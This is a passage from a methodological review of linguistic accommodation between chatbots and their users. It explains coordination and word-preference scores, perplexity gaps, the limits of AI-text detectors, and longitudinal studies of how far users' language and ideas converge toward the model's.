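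Style matching also does not account for how similar the speakers were to begin with. Doyle, Yurovsky and Frank (2016), in *A robust framework for estimating linguistic alignment in Twitter conversations*, imagine someone who uses a word only when their partner's previous message did not contain it. If the partner uses the word in half of all messages, so does this person, and the pair scores close to 1. In their simulations, where everyone started with the same habits, style matching was highest when nobody adapted to their partner.

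The score is unstable for short messages. If 8% of the model's words are articles, a user's eight-word reply scores 0 when it contains no article and 0.78 when it contains one. Litterer and colleagues cite work by Arnet and colleagues in which the scores of messages with about the same true coordination differed by up to 0.15 because of length alone. A researcher can check for this by plotting scores against message length. Pooling all of a user's messages gives a steadier rate but discards the order of the turns.

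The choice of measure may also explain why two studies of film dialogue disagree. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee found coordination on all nine classes of function words in the film scripts they compiled. *Do language models accommodate their users?* used style matching on 1,000 conversations from the same collection, and the scripted replies matched the previous line better than random lines did for only one of the nine classes. The newer sample was also much smaller, which would make weak effects harder to detect.

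### Very common features and very short conversations

Coordination scores depend on how often the model uses a feature, even if the user always reacts to it in the same way. Doyle and colleagues show that the formula can be rewritten as

$$\text{coordination} = \bigl(1 - P(a = 1)\bigr)\bigl(P(b = 1 \mid a = 1) - P(b = 1 \mid a = 0)\bigr)$$

In the worked example, the user's rate is 0.50 after a turn with a negation and 0.25 (30 out of 120) after a turn without one. Her coordination score is the share of turns without a negation times the difference between these two rates, or $0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.15$. If the model writes longer answers, so that 160 of its 200 turns contain a negation, and her two rates stay the same, she will use a negation in 90 replies. Her usual rate will then be 0.45, and her coordination score will fall to 0.05.

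How often a user uses a feature overall also limits her score. A user who puts an article in 95% of her replies cannot score above +0.05 on articles, and one who uses a rare word class in 2% of her replies cannot score below −0.02. Researchers can spot these limits if they report the two rates alongside the difference. If the most common features consistently have the lowest scores, the ceiling may be the reason.

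Doyle and colleagues avoid these limits by working with log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which have no upper or lower bound. In the example, the user's log-odds rise from −1.10 after a turn without a negation to 0 after a turn with one. The difference is 1.10 whether the model uses negation in 80 turns or 160. Their hierarchical alignment model estimates this difference, $\eta_{\text{align}}$, from two sets of counts:

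$$C_{\text{base}} \sim \text{Binomial}\bigl(N_{\text{base}},\ \text{logit}^{-1}(\eta_{\text{base}})\bigr)$$

$$C_{\text{align}} \sim \text{Binomial}\bigl(N_{\text{align}},\ \text{logit}^{-1}(\eta_{\text{base}} + \eta_{\text{align}})\bigr)$$

$N_{\text{base}}$ is the number of turns without the feature (120 in the example), and $C_{\text{base}}$ is the number of replies to those turns that contain the feature (30). $N_{\text{align}}$ and $C_{\text{align}}$ are the same counts for turns with the feature (80 and 40).

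The hierarchy helps when there is little data. Suppose another user has only four exchanges. The model uses a negation in two of them, and she uses one in those two but not in the others. The simple formula gives her a coordination of +0.50, which is too high to trust from four exchanges. The hierarchical model assumes that each pair's values are scattered around an average for its group, which it estimates from everybody's data. Her estimate therefore ends up close to that average, while the estimate for a pair with hundreds of exchanges mostly reflects that pair's own behaviour.

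Doyle and colleagues tested the hierarchical model on 500 simulated pairs who had five exchanges each on average. The simple formula increasingly understated differences in coordination as the feature became more common, while the hierarchical estimates stayed in proportion to the true values. On 228,923 real tweets, both methods found positive coordination for all 14 classes of words. Doyle and colleagues also expected people to coordinate more with users who had far more followers. The simple formula showed no such effect for 13 of the classes and the opposite effect for first-person plural pronouns, but the hierarchical model did detect an influence of power. Litterer and colleagues recommend the hierarchical model, along with a regression by Xu and colleagues that controls for length, but want both tested more thoroughly.

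The hierarchical model still records only whether a message contains a feature. This loses little information in a tweet, but nearly every long chatbot answer contains an article and a preposition, so there are almost no turns without them to compare against. For long answers, it makes more sense to study rarer features or count how often each feature occurs.

### Nouns, and text that the user didn't write

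Function words are a poor guide to whether a user has picked up the model's vocabulary, so *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* also measures coordination on nouns. It takes the 100 most common noun lemmas (dictionary forms, so "errors" counts as "error") in each collection of conversations. Where possible, it keeps only nouns that have a synonym in WordNet, a lexical database. It then applies the coordination formula to each noun and averages the results.

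The synonym rule is meant to select nouns that reflect a choice between words, but it is a loose filter. The English list includes "code", "function" and "student", and someone asking about a function in a program has few other words for it. Noun scores are therefore more likely than function-word scores to reflect a shared topic. The filter was not available for Russian or Turkish, and the Turkish list contains the English words "the" and "and".

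Pasted text can also inflate coordination scores for nouns. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, examined 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, in which user messages had a mean length of 324 words but a median of 18. They attribute the gap partly to long pasted prompts. A user who pastes the model's draft back and asks for one correction will seem to have adopted all of its nouns. The model's score also rises when it summarises a pasted article, because it can hardly avoid repeating the article's nouns.

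Quotation has the same effect on a smaller scale. A user who objects to the model's use of "robust" has to repeat the word. People also send prompts they found online, which someone else wrote. Warning signs include an average far above the median, long runs of words identical to the previous turn, and the same message arriving from many accounts. Researchers can remove those passages and check how far the scores fall.

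### What ChatGPT logs show

*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* applied the coordination formula to WildChat conversations of 2 to 10 exchanges in English, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Turkish and Chinese. It used up to 5,000 conversations in each language. For comparison, it scored two English collections of conversations between people: DailyDialog, which covers everyday topics, and technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Both are old enough to contain little or no machine-written text.

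| Who is replying (English) | Function words | Nouns | Negation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users | .035 | .141 | .081 |
| ChatGPT | .068 | .442 | .213 |
| Speakers in DailyDialog | .036 | .132 | −.005 |
| Ubuntu users asking for help | .022 | .104 | .012 |
| Ubuntu users giving help | .020 | .103 | .011 |

Users coordinated with ChatGPT about as much as people did with one another, except on negation, where they coordinated much more. ChatGPT's average scores for function words and nouns were higher than its users' in all eight languages, and in English its function-word score was about twice theirs. Users' scores ranged from .016 (Chinese) to .052 (Italian) for function words, and from .107 (Portuguese and Turkish) to .144 (Chinese) for nouns.

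The comparison with human conversation is inexact because, by the study's word counts, turns in the English WildChat sample were on average more than ten times as long as those in either human collection. Long model turns contain most function words, which lowers users' scores, as in the negation example. ChatGPT users might therefore react more strongly than the speakers in DailyDialog and still get the same score. Shared subjects and pasted text could raise the scores, especially for nouns, and the study did not include a test that skipped a turn. The evidence rules out a difference between human and computer partners as large as the one in the old picture-naming game, but it doesn't show that people treat the two exactly alike.

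Part of the gap between ChatGPT and its users may also come from length, since a 300-word answer has far more room to repeat a noun from the question than an 18-word reply has to repeat one from the answer. Still, studies using other methods found a gap in the same direction. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o adapted its function words to the user about 1.8 times as much as the user did to it. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* likewise describes accommodation in its Chinese and Hong Kong conversations as led by the AI.

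*Do language models accommodate their users?* compares models' replies with the ones people originally gave at the same point in the conversation, so differences in context can't explain differences between the replies. Models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families matched the length of the previous turn more closely than people did in 62.5% of comparisons, and reused more of its words in 79.2%. They repeated its proper nouns more than people did in only 35.4%.

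Models with only pretraining generally matched the conversation more than models trained further to follow instructions, probably because the further training encourages a model to add new information instead of continuing in the same way. The exception was that instruction-trained models repeated more proper nouns. How much a model adapts depends on its training, so it is risky to apply the WildChat figures in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* to current chatbots. Those conversations were with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

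### Whether similarity grows during a conversation

Studies of WildChat have found flat, rising and falling trends over a conversation. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* found mostly flat ones. It fitted straight lines to coordination scores by turn, separately for users and ChatGPT, in each of eight languages and for both kinds of words. Only 10 of the 32 slopes were statistically significant, and their directions were mixed. On function words, for example, coordination rose for both sides in Russian and fell for both in Portuguese. English-speaking users showed no significant trend on either kind of word.

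Steady coordination can still add up to growing similarity. Suppose that 8% of the model's words are articles and 4% of the user's are, and that each of her replies closes a tenth of the remaining gap. Her rate rises to 4.4%, then 4.76%, and after ten replies the gap has shrunk from 4 percentage points to about 1.4, even though her coordination stayed constant. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* makes the same point in a footnote. Similarity grows only if part of each shift persists. If she slipped back to 4% before each new reply, her coordination could be just as steady and the gap would never close.

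To look for growing similarity directly, Chen and colleagues compared users with their own partner and with other people's. They represented each turn by its rates of ten classes of function words and calculated how similar each user turn was to the model's previous turn. They then calculated its similarity to a random model turn from another conversation. Their regression was

$$S_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Within}_{ij} + \beta_2\,\text{Turn}_{ij} + \beta_3\,\text{Within}_{ij} \times \text{Turn}_{ij} + u_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

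where $S_{ij}$ is the similarity for comparison $i$ in conversation $j$, Within is 1 for the user's real partner and 0 for the random turn, $u_j$ allows for differences between conversations and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining error. $\beta_1$ is the average extra similarity to the real partner, and $\beta_3$ is how much that extra similarity grows with each turn.

Users' turns were more similar to their own partner's turns by .037. This figure partly reflects the model's adaptation to users, so Chen and colleagues also compared each model turn with the user's previous turn. The extra similarity was .171 for the model's first answer and averaged .068 over the next ten turns, without growing over those turns. For users, it grew by about .004 per turn. Because the model's extra similarity was stable after its first answer, they attribute the growth to the users.

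The growth came entirely from second-person and first-person singular pronouns. It was small, at 0.22 and 0.14 standard deviations over nine turns, and did not appear in conversations about coding. Only 50.2% of conversations had an upward slope in overall similarity. When Chen and colleagues left out the first of the ten turns, the growth was no longer statistically significant, although they note that this also left less data.

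They interpret the result as users moving toward GPT-4o's habit of saying "I" rarely and "you" moderately often, but their method is not well suited to showing that. The random turns also came from GPT-4o, so a user who moved toward its general style would become more similar to them too, and the subtraction would remove most of the change. Similarity to the random turns stayed flat ($\beta_2 = +.0003$, easily due to chance), which suggests that users' overall mix of function words did not move toward the model's usual mix within ten turns. Users did say "I" less as conversations went on, but so did strangers in Switchboard, an older collection of recorded telephone calls, so the decline may have little to do with AI.

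Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, report a persistent decline in coordination instead. They analysed 15,881 WildChat conversations with models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 Mini, and scored neighbouring turns on a combination of shared vocabulary, function words, polite phrases and emotional tone. Each part of the score is symmetric and none subtracts the speaker's usual rate, so a decline could come from either the user or the model. The vocabulary part is the number of different words the two turns share, divided by the number of different words across both turns. If a user's reply contains 15 different words, all of them from a model turn with 150, it scores only 0.10. This part of the score can therefore fall because users write shorter messages as the conversation goes on, even if they take a larger share of their words from the model.

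## Scoring how much a text resembles a model's writing

Text that a user writes without the model's help isn't a reply to anything the model said, so researchers have to compare it with the model's general habits. The most direct way is to identify the words the model overuses and look for them in the user's text.

### Building a word-preference score

A word-preference score measures how much more often a model uses a word than people do in comparable texts. Yakura and colleagues built theirs by comparing human texts with versions edited by models. Both versions cover the same subject, so differences in vocabulary come mostly from the model.

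The researchers collected texts from before ChatGPT's release, including emails, student essays and podcast transcripts, though their main score uses only about 18,000 scientific abstracts. They had three GPT models edit the texts, with separate prompts to polish them, improve them or rephrase them more clearly. They then removed very common words, such as "and", and reduced the rest to stems, so "delves" and "delving" count as one word. They also dropped words like "polish" and "certainly", which kept appearing in the models' replies because of the prompts.

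If $n$ of $N$ texts contain a word, its smoothed document frequency is $p = (n+1)/(N+1)$. The score for one combination of texts, model and prompt is the log-odds ratio:

$$\text{LOR} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{model}}}{1-p_{\text{model}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{human}}}{1-p_{\text{human}}}$$

Suppose a word appears in 1% of the human texts and 20% of the edited ones. Its log-odds are $\ln(0.01/0.99) = -4.6$ and $\ln(0.20/0.80) = -1.4$, so the log-odds ratio is about 3.2, and the word's odds of appearing are about 25 times higher in an edited text. A log-odds ratio of 0 means the word is equally common in both sets of texts, and a negative one means the model uses the word less than people do.

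The added 1 keeps the ratio from becoming infinite when a word appears in no human text. For example, a word that appears in 50 of 1,000 edited texts and in no human text scores 4.0. If one human text had contained the word, the score would have been 3.3. Because rare words have such unstable scores, Yakura and colleagues kept only words that appeared in at least 0.1% of either the human or the edited texts.

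They count documents rather than occurrences to measure how widely a word is used. An abstract about the Swift programming language might contain "swift" ten times, and a plain word count would give it as much weight as ten abstracts that each used the word once. Counting documents also reduces the effect of length, although a longer text still has more chances to contain any given word.

The score also depends on the model, the prompt and the kind of text, and nobody knows how real use divides among them. Yakura and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 random sets of weights from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which treats every way of dividing the total as equally likely. They used each set to average the human and the model frequencies over all combinations, and took the log-odds ratio. The word's final score is the median of the 1,000 results. "Delve" scored highest, above 4, and "underscore",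 "meticulous" and "swift" were among the words above 2.5.

### From scored words to a scored text

To score a text, a researcher can average the scores of the different words in it, or count high-scoring marker words per 10,000 words. Either figure, $x$, needs two anchors before it means much:

$$S = \frac{x - h}{m - h}$$

Here $h$ is the average for comparable human texts from before 2022 and $m$ is the average for the frozen reference. If people write 10 marker words per 10,000, the model writes 40 and a user writes 16, her score is $6/30 = 0.20$.

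Marker words are too rare to measure a single essay well. At 16 per 10,000 words, a 500-word essay contains 0.8 of them on average, and almost half would contain none. A rise in the score from 0.20 to 0.25 corresponds to an increase from 16 to 17.5 marker words per 10,000. Because counts vary by chance, a researcher would need nearly 600,000 words from each date to distinguish those two rates with 95% confidence. Pooling many people's samples can supply that much text, but a study of individuals needs a score that uses more of the words in each sample.

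A score built from edits may also be wrong for people who mostly read a chatbot's answers. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared human texts with about 40,000 model-generated texts and 273,420 model-edited ones. On average, the generated texts had lexical diversity (variety of vocabulary) two standard deviations higher than the human texts. They also had higher entropy, meaning that their words were more evenly distributed in frequency. Editing raised lexical diversity only slightly and lowered entropy. A user who picked up the habits of generated text could therefore move in a direction that an edit-based score misses.

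*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares a model's continuations of news texts with human continuations, which avoids editing. In the English samples, the model used "emphasize" 5,180 times and people used it 16 times. The closest equivalent for a study of chatbot users is to compare the model's answers to standard requests with people's unaided answers to the same requests.

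### Scores that don't need a word list

A language model assigns a probability to any text, and perplexity measures how poorly it predicts that text. Doshi and Li (2025), in *Writing in Symbiosis*, compare predictions from GPT-2 Medium, which they trained only on text from before 2022, with those from the more recent Llama-3-8B. For a text $x$ with $|x|$ characters, the perplexity gap is

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{-\ln p_{\text{old}}(x)}{|x|} - \frac{-\ln p_{\text{new}}(x)}{|x|}$$

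If the log-probability of a 1,000-character text is −900 under the old model and −700 under the new one, the gap per character is $0.90 - 0.70 = 0.20$. Dividing by the number of characters makes the models comparable even though they split text into different pieces. The new model is much larger and should predict most texts better, so Doshi and Li compare each text with the same author's other texts. If the gaps for those other texts average 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.05, this text scores $(0.20 - 0.15)/0.05 = +1$.

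The perplexity gap uses every word and can pick up habits that nobody thought to list. But the old model will also predict a text about events after 2022 less well, so Doshi and Li balanced and adjusted for topics. A more basic problem is that their version of Llama has only been through pretraining, so it can predict a text well even if the text doesn't resemble any chatbot's default style. In van Nuenen's study, GPT-2 also predicted the rewritten stories better than the originals. Both terms of the formula can therefore fall as a text becomes more like a model's, and the gap may not grow. Before relying on the gap, a researcher should check that it is larger for the frozen reference than for human texts on the same subjects.

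Embeddings represent texts as vectors (lists of numbers), with similar vectors for texts with similar meanings. The score is the cosine similarity between the user's vector $u$ and the average vector $v$ of the reference, $u \cdot v / (|u||v|)$. It measures similarity in content better than similarity in style. In van Nuenen's study, the average similarity between originals and rewrites was 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts, although the rewriting had changed the style a great deal. If a user kept making her own points but adopted the model's style, her score from an ordinary embedding would hardly change. Some researchers have instead trained embeddings to recognise authors by their style, but a change in such a vector doesn't show which habits changed.

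*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and rises as those proportions differ more. By this measure, GPT-5 mini's revisions were nearly three times as far from the first draft as human revisions were. The measure works well for showing how much an editor replaced, but it doesn't show whether the new wording is closer to a model's. A user's divergence from her earlier writing can also rise because she took up a new hobby.

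Counts of grammatical and rhetorical features are easier to interpret. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models use more nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "commitment") and more present participial clauses, while people more often mark how sure they are. In van Nuenen's rewrites, commas rose by 67% and contractions fell by 31%. However, contractions fell most in transcripts of speech and rose slightly in recollections that were already formal. The models seem to move both informal and formal texts toward a middling level of formality, so a researcher has to score how close a text is to the reference rather than treat fewer contractions as more model-like.

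A classifier can combine these features into one score. With 14 of them, Shan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression,

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Bigl(\beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{14} \beta_i x_i\Bigr)$$

where $x_i$ are the standardised features, $\beta_i$ their weights and $\sigma$ the function that turns the sum into a probability. It told generated from human text with over 90% accuracy for seven of the eight models, and 79% for GPT-OSS 120B. For measuring drift, the sum inside the brackets is more useful than the probability, which squeezes most human texts into a narrow range near 0.

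These features probably go out of date more slowly than word lists, because they shifted the same way under all of van Nuenen's models. But they also change for reasons unrelated to AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich et al., 2026) found that papers at a large computing conference had begun to use more complex words before their authors could have used a chatbot.

### What AI-text detectors can't tell

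One option is to use a commercial detector such as Pangram or GPTZero, which estimates whether a model wrote a text. Both do well on clear cases. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested them on 200 human texts and on texts from recent models, and neither made a mistake. They agree less about ordinary published writing. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated, and GPTZero classified 108 of them as human.

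A detector can be accurate on clear cases and still measure resemblance poorly. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) sent the detector Pangram 18 texts by six models with different writing habits, and it rated every one 100% AI-generated. If a detector likewise rates every human text 0%, a user's writing could move a fifth of the way toward the model's and still score 0%.

A detector also has only the text to go on. If one person copies a paragraph from a chatbot and another writes the same paragraph herself after a year of reading chatbot answers, both must get the same result. Bayes' rule shows why more training data won't solve this:

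$$\frac{P(\text{model} \mid x)}{P(\text{human} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{model})}{P(x \mid \text{human})} \times \frac{P(\text{model})}{P(\text{human})}$$

As people start to write more like a model, a detector trained on older human texts will overestimate the odds that the model wrote a text. Suppose a stylistic feature appears in 50% of model texts and 1% of human ones. Finding it multiplies the odds that a model wrote the text by 50. If people converge until 10% of them write that way unaided, finding it should multiply the odds by only 5, but the detector will still multiply them by 50.

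*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the abstracts from 2013–15 but 14.9% and 8.9%, respectively, of those from 2023–25. A model may have written or edited the flagged abstracts, or their authors may have adopted its style. Even light editing can trigger a detector. Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts after a model had refined them.

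Using a detector to remove model-written text from supposedly unaided samples would also remove the people who had converged most, so the study would underestimate drift. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording how participants write or by having them write under supervision.

### How scores go out of date

Yakura and colleagues report odds ratios for "delve" of about 380 in arXiv abstracts edited by GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 with GPT-4-turbo, 40 with GPT-4o and 0.7 with GPT-5. The corresponding log-odds ratios fall from 5.9 to −0.4. A user who converged toward GPT-5 would therefore use "delve" slightly less than people did before ChatGPT, and if she were scored with a word list from 2023, she would appear to be moving away from the model.

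Models' preferences for other words have changed too. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models from four companies rewrite 2,000 abstracts from 2022 and write titles for them. Newer models had dropped "intricate" as well as "delve", and some of them favoured "via" and "beyond" in titles. Most of the models strongly preferred "furthermore", but GPT-5 nano did not. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Lee (2026) found that a Korean company's model from late 2024 favoured the words that had peaked in Korean abstracts that year. This suggests that some word preferences depend more on a model's generation than on the company that made it.

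Roongta and colleagues made the widest set of measurements for models of 2026, giving 112 everyday writing tasks to 18 of them, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. In emails, essays, workplace chat and social posts, the typical model used "delve", "tapestry" and "hope this email finds you" no more than people did. Em dashes were the clearest remaining sign, with model averages of 1.5 to 16.5 per 1,000 words, compared with at most 0.041 in the human collections. Those collections include old office emails and tweets, whose writers may have avoided em dashes because they were awkward to type. Van Nuenen's comparison is less open to this objection because it compares each story with its own rewrite. The share of texts with at least one dash rose from 26% in the originals to 72% in the rewrites.

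A model's word preferences also depend on the genre. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66%. Neither word would help much in scoring emails. Human habits vary by genre too: Yakura and colleagues found that people rarely use "underscore" in essays, so a model that adds it stands out more there than in abstracts.

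A new verbal habit can appear in a single version of a model and for only some users. After users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked its verbal tics and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Press reports and complaints about a model's pet phrases are good leads, but they are only anecdotes until someone counts the phrases in the model's output and in comparable human text.

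Outside companies can't measure habits in ChatGPT's traffic the way OpenAI did, but they can rebuild a word-preference score for each new model version by the same method. The new output should match the genre of the samples and use any personality settings the participants use.

### Checking a score before using it

A researcher should choose the marker words on one set of texts and test them on another, because some words will look like markers in the first set by chance. Lee chose marker words using half of the journals and measured them in the other half. The held-out texts should also include some that a model has only partly changed. Shan and colleagues asked models to change about 30%, 50% or 70% of a text and then measured how much the models had actually changed. A usable score should rise steadily with the amount changed, since participants are far more likely to move part of the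 way toward a model than all of it.

Placebo words are words with preference scores near 0 that were about as common as the markers before the study. If users also start using these words more, they may just be writing longer texts or drawing on a larger vocabulary. Another version of this check shuffles the scores among the words many times and recalculates the drift each time. The real drift should exceed nearly all of the shuffled results.

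Running a method on texts from before 2022 shows how much convergence it reports when there can't be any. Lee ran his analysis on years before ChatGPT and found a false excess of 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points for single words, so he treats only larger values as a signal. For a study of drift, the best test is to run the same calculation on two samples from each of many people, written a year apart and before 2022. The false-positive rate also depends on the threshold. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero rarely labelled essays from before ChatGPT as AI-written, but the false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident results.

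Resemblance scores need separate testing on non-native writers, because detectors can mistake their unaided writing for a model's. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on English-test essays by Chinese students. One detector flagged nearly 98% of them, while essays by native speakers rarely caused errors. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) suggests this is likely because non-native writing, like model text, often has low perplexity. The detection company Turnitin reported that its tool showed a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, but many unaided samples are that short.

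A study of drift that includes people still learning English also needs a comparison group of learners at the same level. A year of lessons may widen learners' vocabulary and make their sentences more formal, and both changes would make their writing more like the model's even if they had never used it.

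## Following the same people after and between sessions

The amount of convergence researchers find depends partly on when they collect the samples. A description recorded a minute after a conversation may contain words the speaker will have stopped using by the next morning. Researchers who follow the same people have waited from three minutes to several years, and those who waited longest had the least control over what people did in the meantime.

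### A few minutes later

The clearest evidence of carry-over comes from a picture-guessing game run by Yakura and colleagues. They prepared 18 pairs of synonyms, including "mug" and "cup", "fix" and "repair", and "glossy" and "shiny", and used nine pairs with each player. A chatbot based on GPT-4o kept to one word from each pair and used that word in four of the 12 rounds. In each round, the player saw six pictures, and the chatbot described one of them using a noun, a verb and an adjective from its set of words. The player guessed which one, learned whether that was right, and then described the correct picture aloud.

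Players were randomly assigned one word from each pair, and the result depends on that random assignment. If the chatbot had always said "cup" and 70% of players then said "cup" too, it might have influenced none of them, since "cup" is the usual word. With random assignment, the "cup" and "mug" groups should contain about the same share of people who would have said "mug" anyway. If 45% of the "mug" group later say "mug" and only 15% of the "cup" group do, the 30-point difference comes from the chatbot, apart from sampling error. Random assignment also rules out the possibility that the model had only picked up a word that was already becoming fashionable.

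After three minutes of puzzles, players described new pictures without the chatbot and still preferred its words. The gap between how often they used the chatbot's word and how often they used the alternative had shrunk from 44 percentage points to 36, so about four fifths of the effect remained. The effect held for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

Finally, the players saw both words next to a picture and chose the one they would rather use. They picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. This effect is weaker than the effect in speech, probably because a player who can see both words doesn't have to rely on whichever comes to mind first. Few players can have been trying to please the researchers, since hardly any said, when asked just before this task, that they had noticed the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

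The 36-point difference probably overstates how far the chatbot moved people from their ordinary usage. The chatbot used one of the two words with every player, so the figure compares two groups pushed in opposite directions. If both pushes were equally strong, each moved people about 18 points from what they would have said without a chatbot. A third group, playing with a chatbot that avoided both words, would have allowed a direct measurement of each shift.

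Three minutes is also too short to tell how long the effect lasts, because very different forgetting curves fit the same two measurements. If the effect shrank by the same proportion every three minutes, an hour would leave

$$44 \times \left(\frac{36}{44}\right)^{20} \approx 0.8 \text{ points}$$

But people might lose a little right away and keep the rest for weeks. Yakura and colleagues describe their result as only an early signal.

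Players may have kept using the chatbot's words partly because the later test was very similar to the game. They again described one picture out of six so that somebody could identify it. Anything that reminded them of the game might have brought the chatbot's words back, as Horton and Gerrig's explanation of partner effects would predict. Players had also said many of those words aloud during the game, so they may have been repeating themselves as much as the chatbot. A researcher could check both possibilities by having some players only read the chatbot's descriptions, and by testing everyone the next day on an unrelated task, such as writing an advertisement for a second-hand kitchen.

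Entrainment can carry over only if it happens in the first place, and many chatbot conversations may produce little of it. In *Mind the Style* (2026), people had short, practical conversations with different versions of a chatbot called NAVI. Their messages did not generally become friendlier, more direct, longer or closer in style to the version they were using. The researchers found some alignment in pronouns, numbers, references to time and work-related words, but advise caution about it. In the picture game, players repeatedly name things the chatbot has just named, so its results are probably near the upper end of what a short conversation can produce.

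### A week and a month later

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 61 university students to do creative tasks with or without ChatGPT. Each day for a week, the students had three minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a brick, and then as long as they liked to solve a product problem, such as inventing new functions for virtual-reality glasses. Everyone worked unaided on the first and seventh days, and 31 students had ChatGPT on the five days in between. About a month after the study began, all of them listed uses for a sponge, again unaided.

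The students with ChatGPT were more creative only while they had it. Raters who didn't know which group a student was in gave the ChatGPT users' lists of uses from the sixth day an average novelty score of 39.8, against 14.8 for the comparison group. The next day, without ChatGPT, the scores were 17.6 and 13.0, a difference that could be due to chance. The results for the sponge are harder to interpret because the two groups' novelty scores are nearly equal in one table, while the former ChatGPT users have a statistically significant advantage in another.

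Liu and colleagues also measured how alike the students' ideas were, using the cosine similarity between embeddings of their answers. These are the results for the lists of uses:

| Day | ChatGPT group | Comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unaided) | 0.35 | 0.36 | −0.01 |
| 2–6 (average, one group using ChatGPT) | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 7 (unaided) | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 30 (unaided) | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

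Most of the extra similarity disappeared when people stopped using ChatGPT, but some remained. The difference between the groups on day 30 was nearly half the average difference during use. It was also twice the difference on day 7, which is odd because a lasting effect should fade or hold steady. The increase may be due to chance, or sponges may leave more room than the previous object for the groups to differ.

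The study's other measures gave mixed results. The writing of students who had used ChatGPT still had more strings of text in common on both day 7 and day 30. But when Liu and colleagues plotted the ideas on a two-dimensional map, the two groups' ideas for the first task were about equally spread out on day 7. The former ChatGPT users' ideas were more tightly packed only on day 30.

Similarity scores can also make a small study's results look more certain than they are. A group of 31 people contains 465 pairs, and each person belongs to 30 of them, so a single student with very typical ideas raises many of the similarities at once. A significance test that treats the pairs as independent will give p-values that are too low. It is safer to shuffle people, rather than pairs, between the groups many times and count how often chance produces a difference at least as large as the observed one.

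Liu and colleagues conclude that the students kept giving "AI-like" answers, but similarity among students is evidence of homogenisation, not of convergence toward ChatGPT. A researcher could test for convergence by comparing the students' ideas for a sponge with a fixed collection of ChatGPT's. The students might have learned a common routine from ChatGPT, such as going through uses by category. The comparison group might also have become more varied after five more days of inventing everything themselves.

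A meta-analysis gives this finding some support. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of creative work and found that AI use made people's output slightly more similar. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026) reports an average effect of $d = 0.334$, about a third of a standard deviation. That figure mostly concerns work done with AI. A few of the studies also gave people new tasks afterwards, and the effect seemed to persist in those tasks. The researchers told Dolan (2026) that this evidence was preliminary, as reported in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*.

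De Rooij and Biskjaer compare the effect to fixation, in which seeing examples limits the ideas people have later. If that is the cause, examples written by a person might have the same effect. An experiment could test this by giving the comparison group a fixed set of human ideas every day while the other group uses a chatbot.

### Five days of conversation

The Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut and colleagues had 16 times as many participants as the creativity experiment, but measured attitudes and behaviour rather than vocabulary. Participants talked about relationships with a chatbot that had information from their earlier conversations, one that had a profile based on a survey they had filled in, or one that had no information about them. With each session, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, rated it as more competent and useful, and disclosed more about themselves.

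To separate changes that all the groups shared from changes that depended on the chatbot, the researchers fitted a regression with terms for session number, chatbot type and their interaction. Felt closeness rose by 0.15 points per session, and the interactions were close to zero, so personalisation didn't make it rise faster. Because the trial had no group without a chatbot, the shared rise may partly reflect answering the same questionnaire five times.

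After the first conversation in the trial, people with the survey-based chatbot were 0.39 points less inclined to take its advice than people with the chatbot that knew nothing about them. Their willingness then rose faster than the other group's, and most of the gap had closed by the fifth day. A study that ended after one conversation would have found that this kind of personalisation makes people less willing to take advice, and would have missed how much the gap later narrowed.

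The chatbot memory study also shows why researchers shouldn't rely on people's own accounts of how they have changed. Participants whose chatbot remembered them did not report disclosing more than the others. Yet the number of personal disclosures in their messages grew by about 0.25 per session, compared with 0.16 for people whose chatbot knew nothing about them. People are probably no better at noticing a change in their own vocabulary, since few players in the picture game noticed the chatbot's.

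### Months and years

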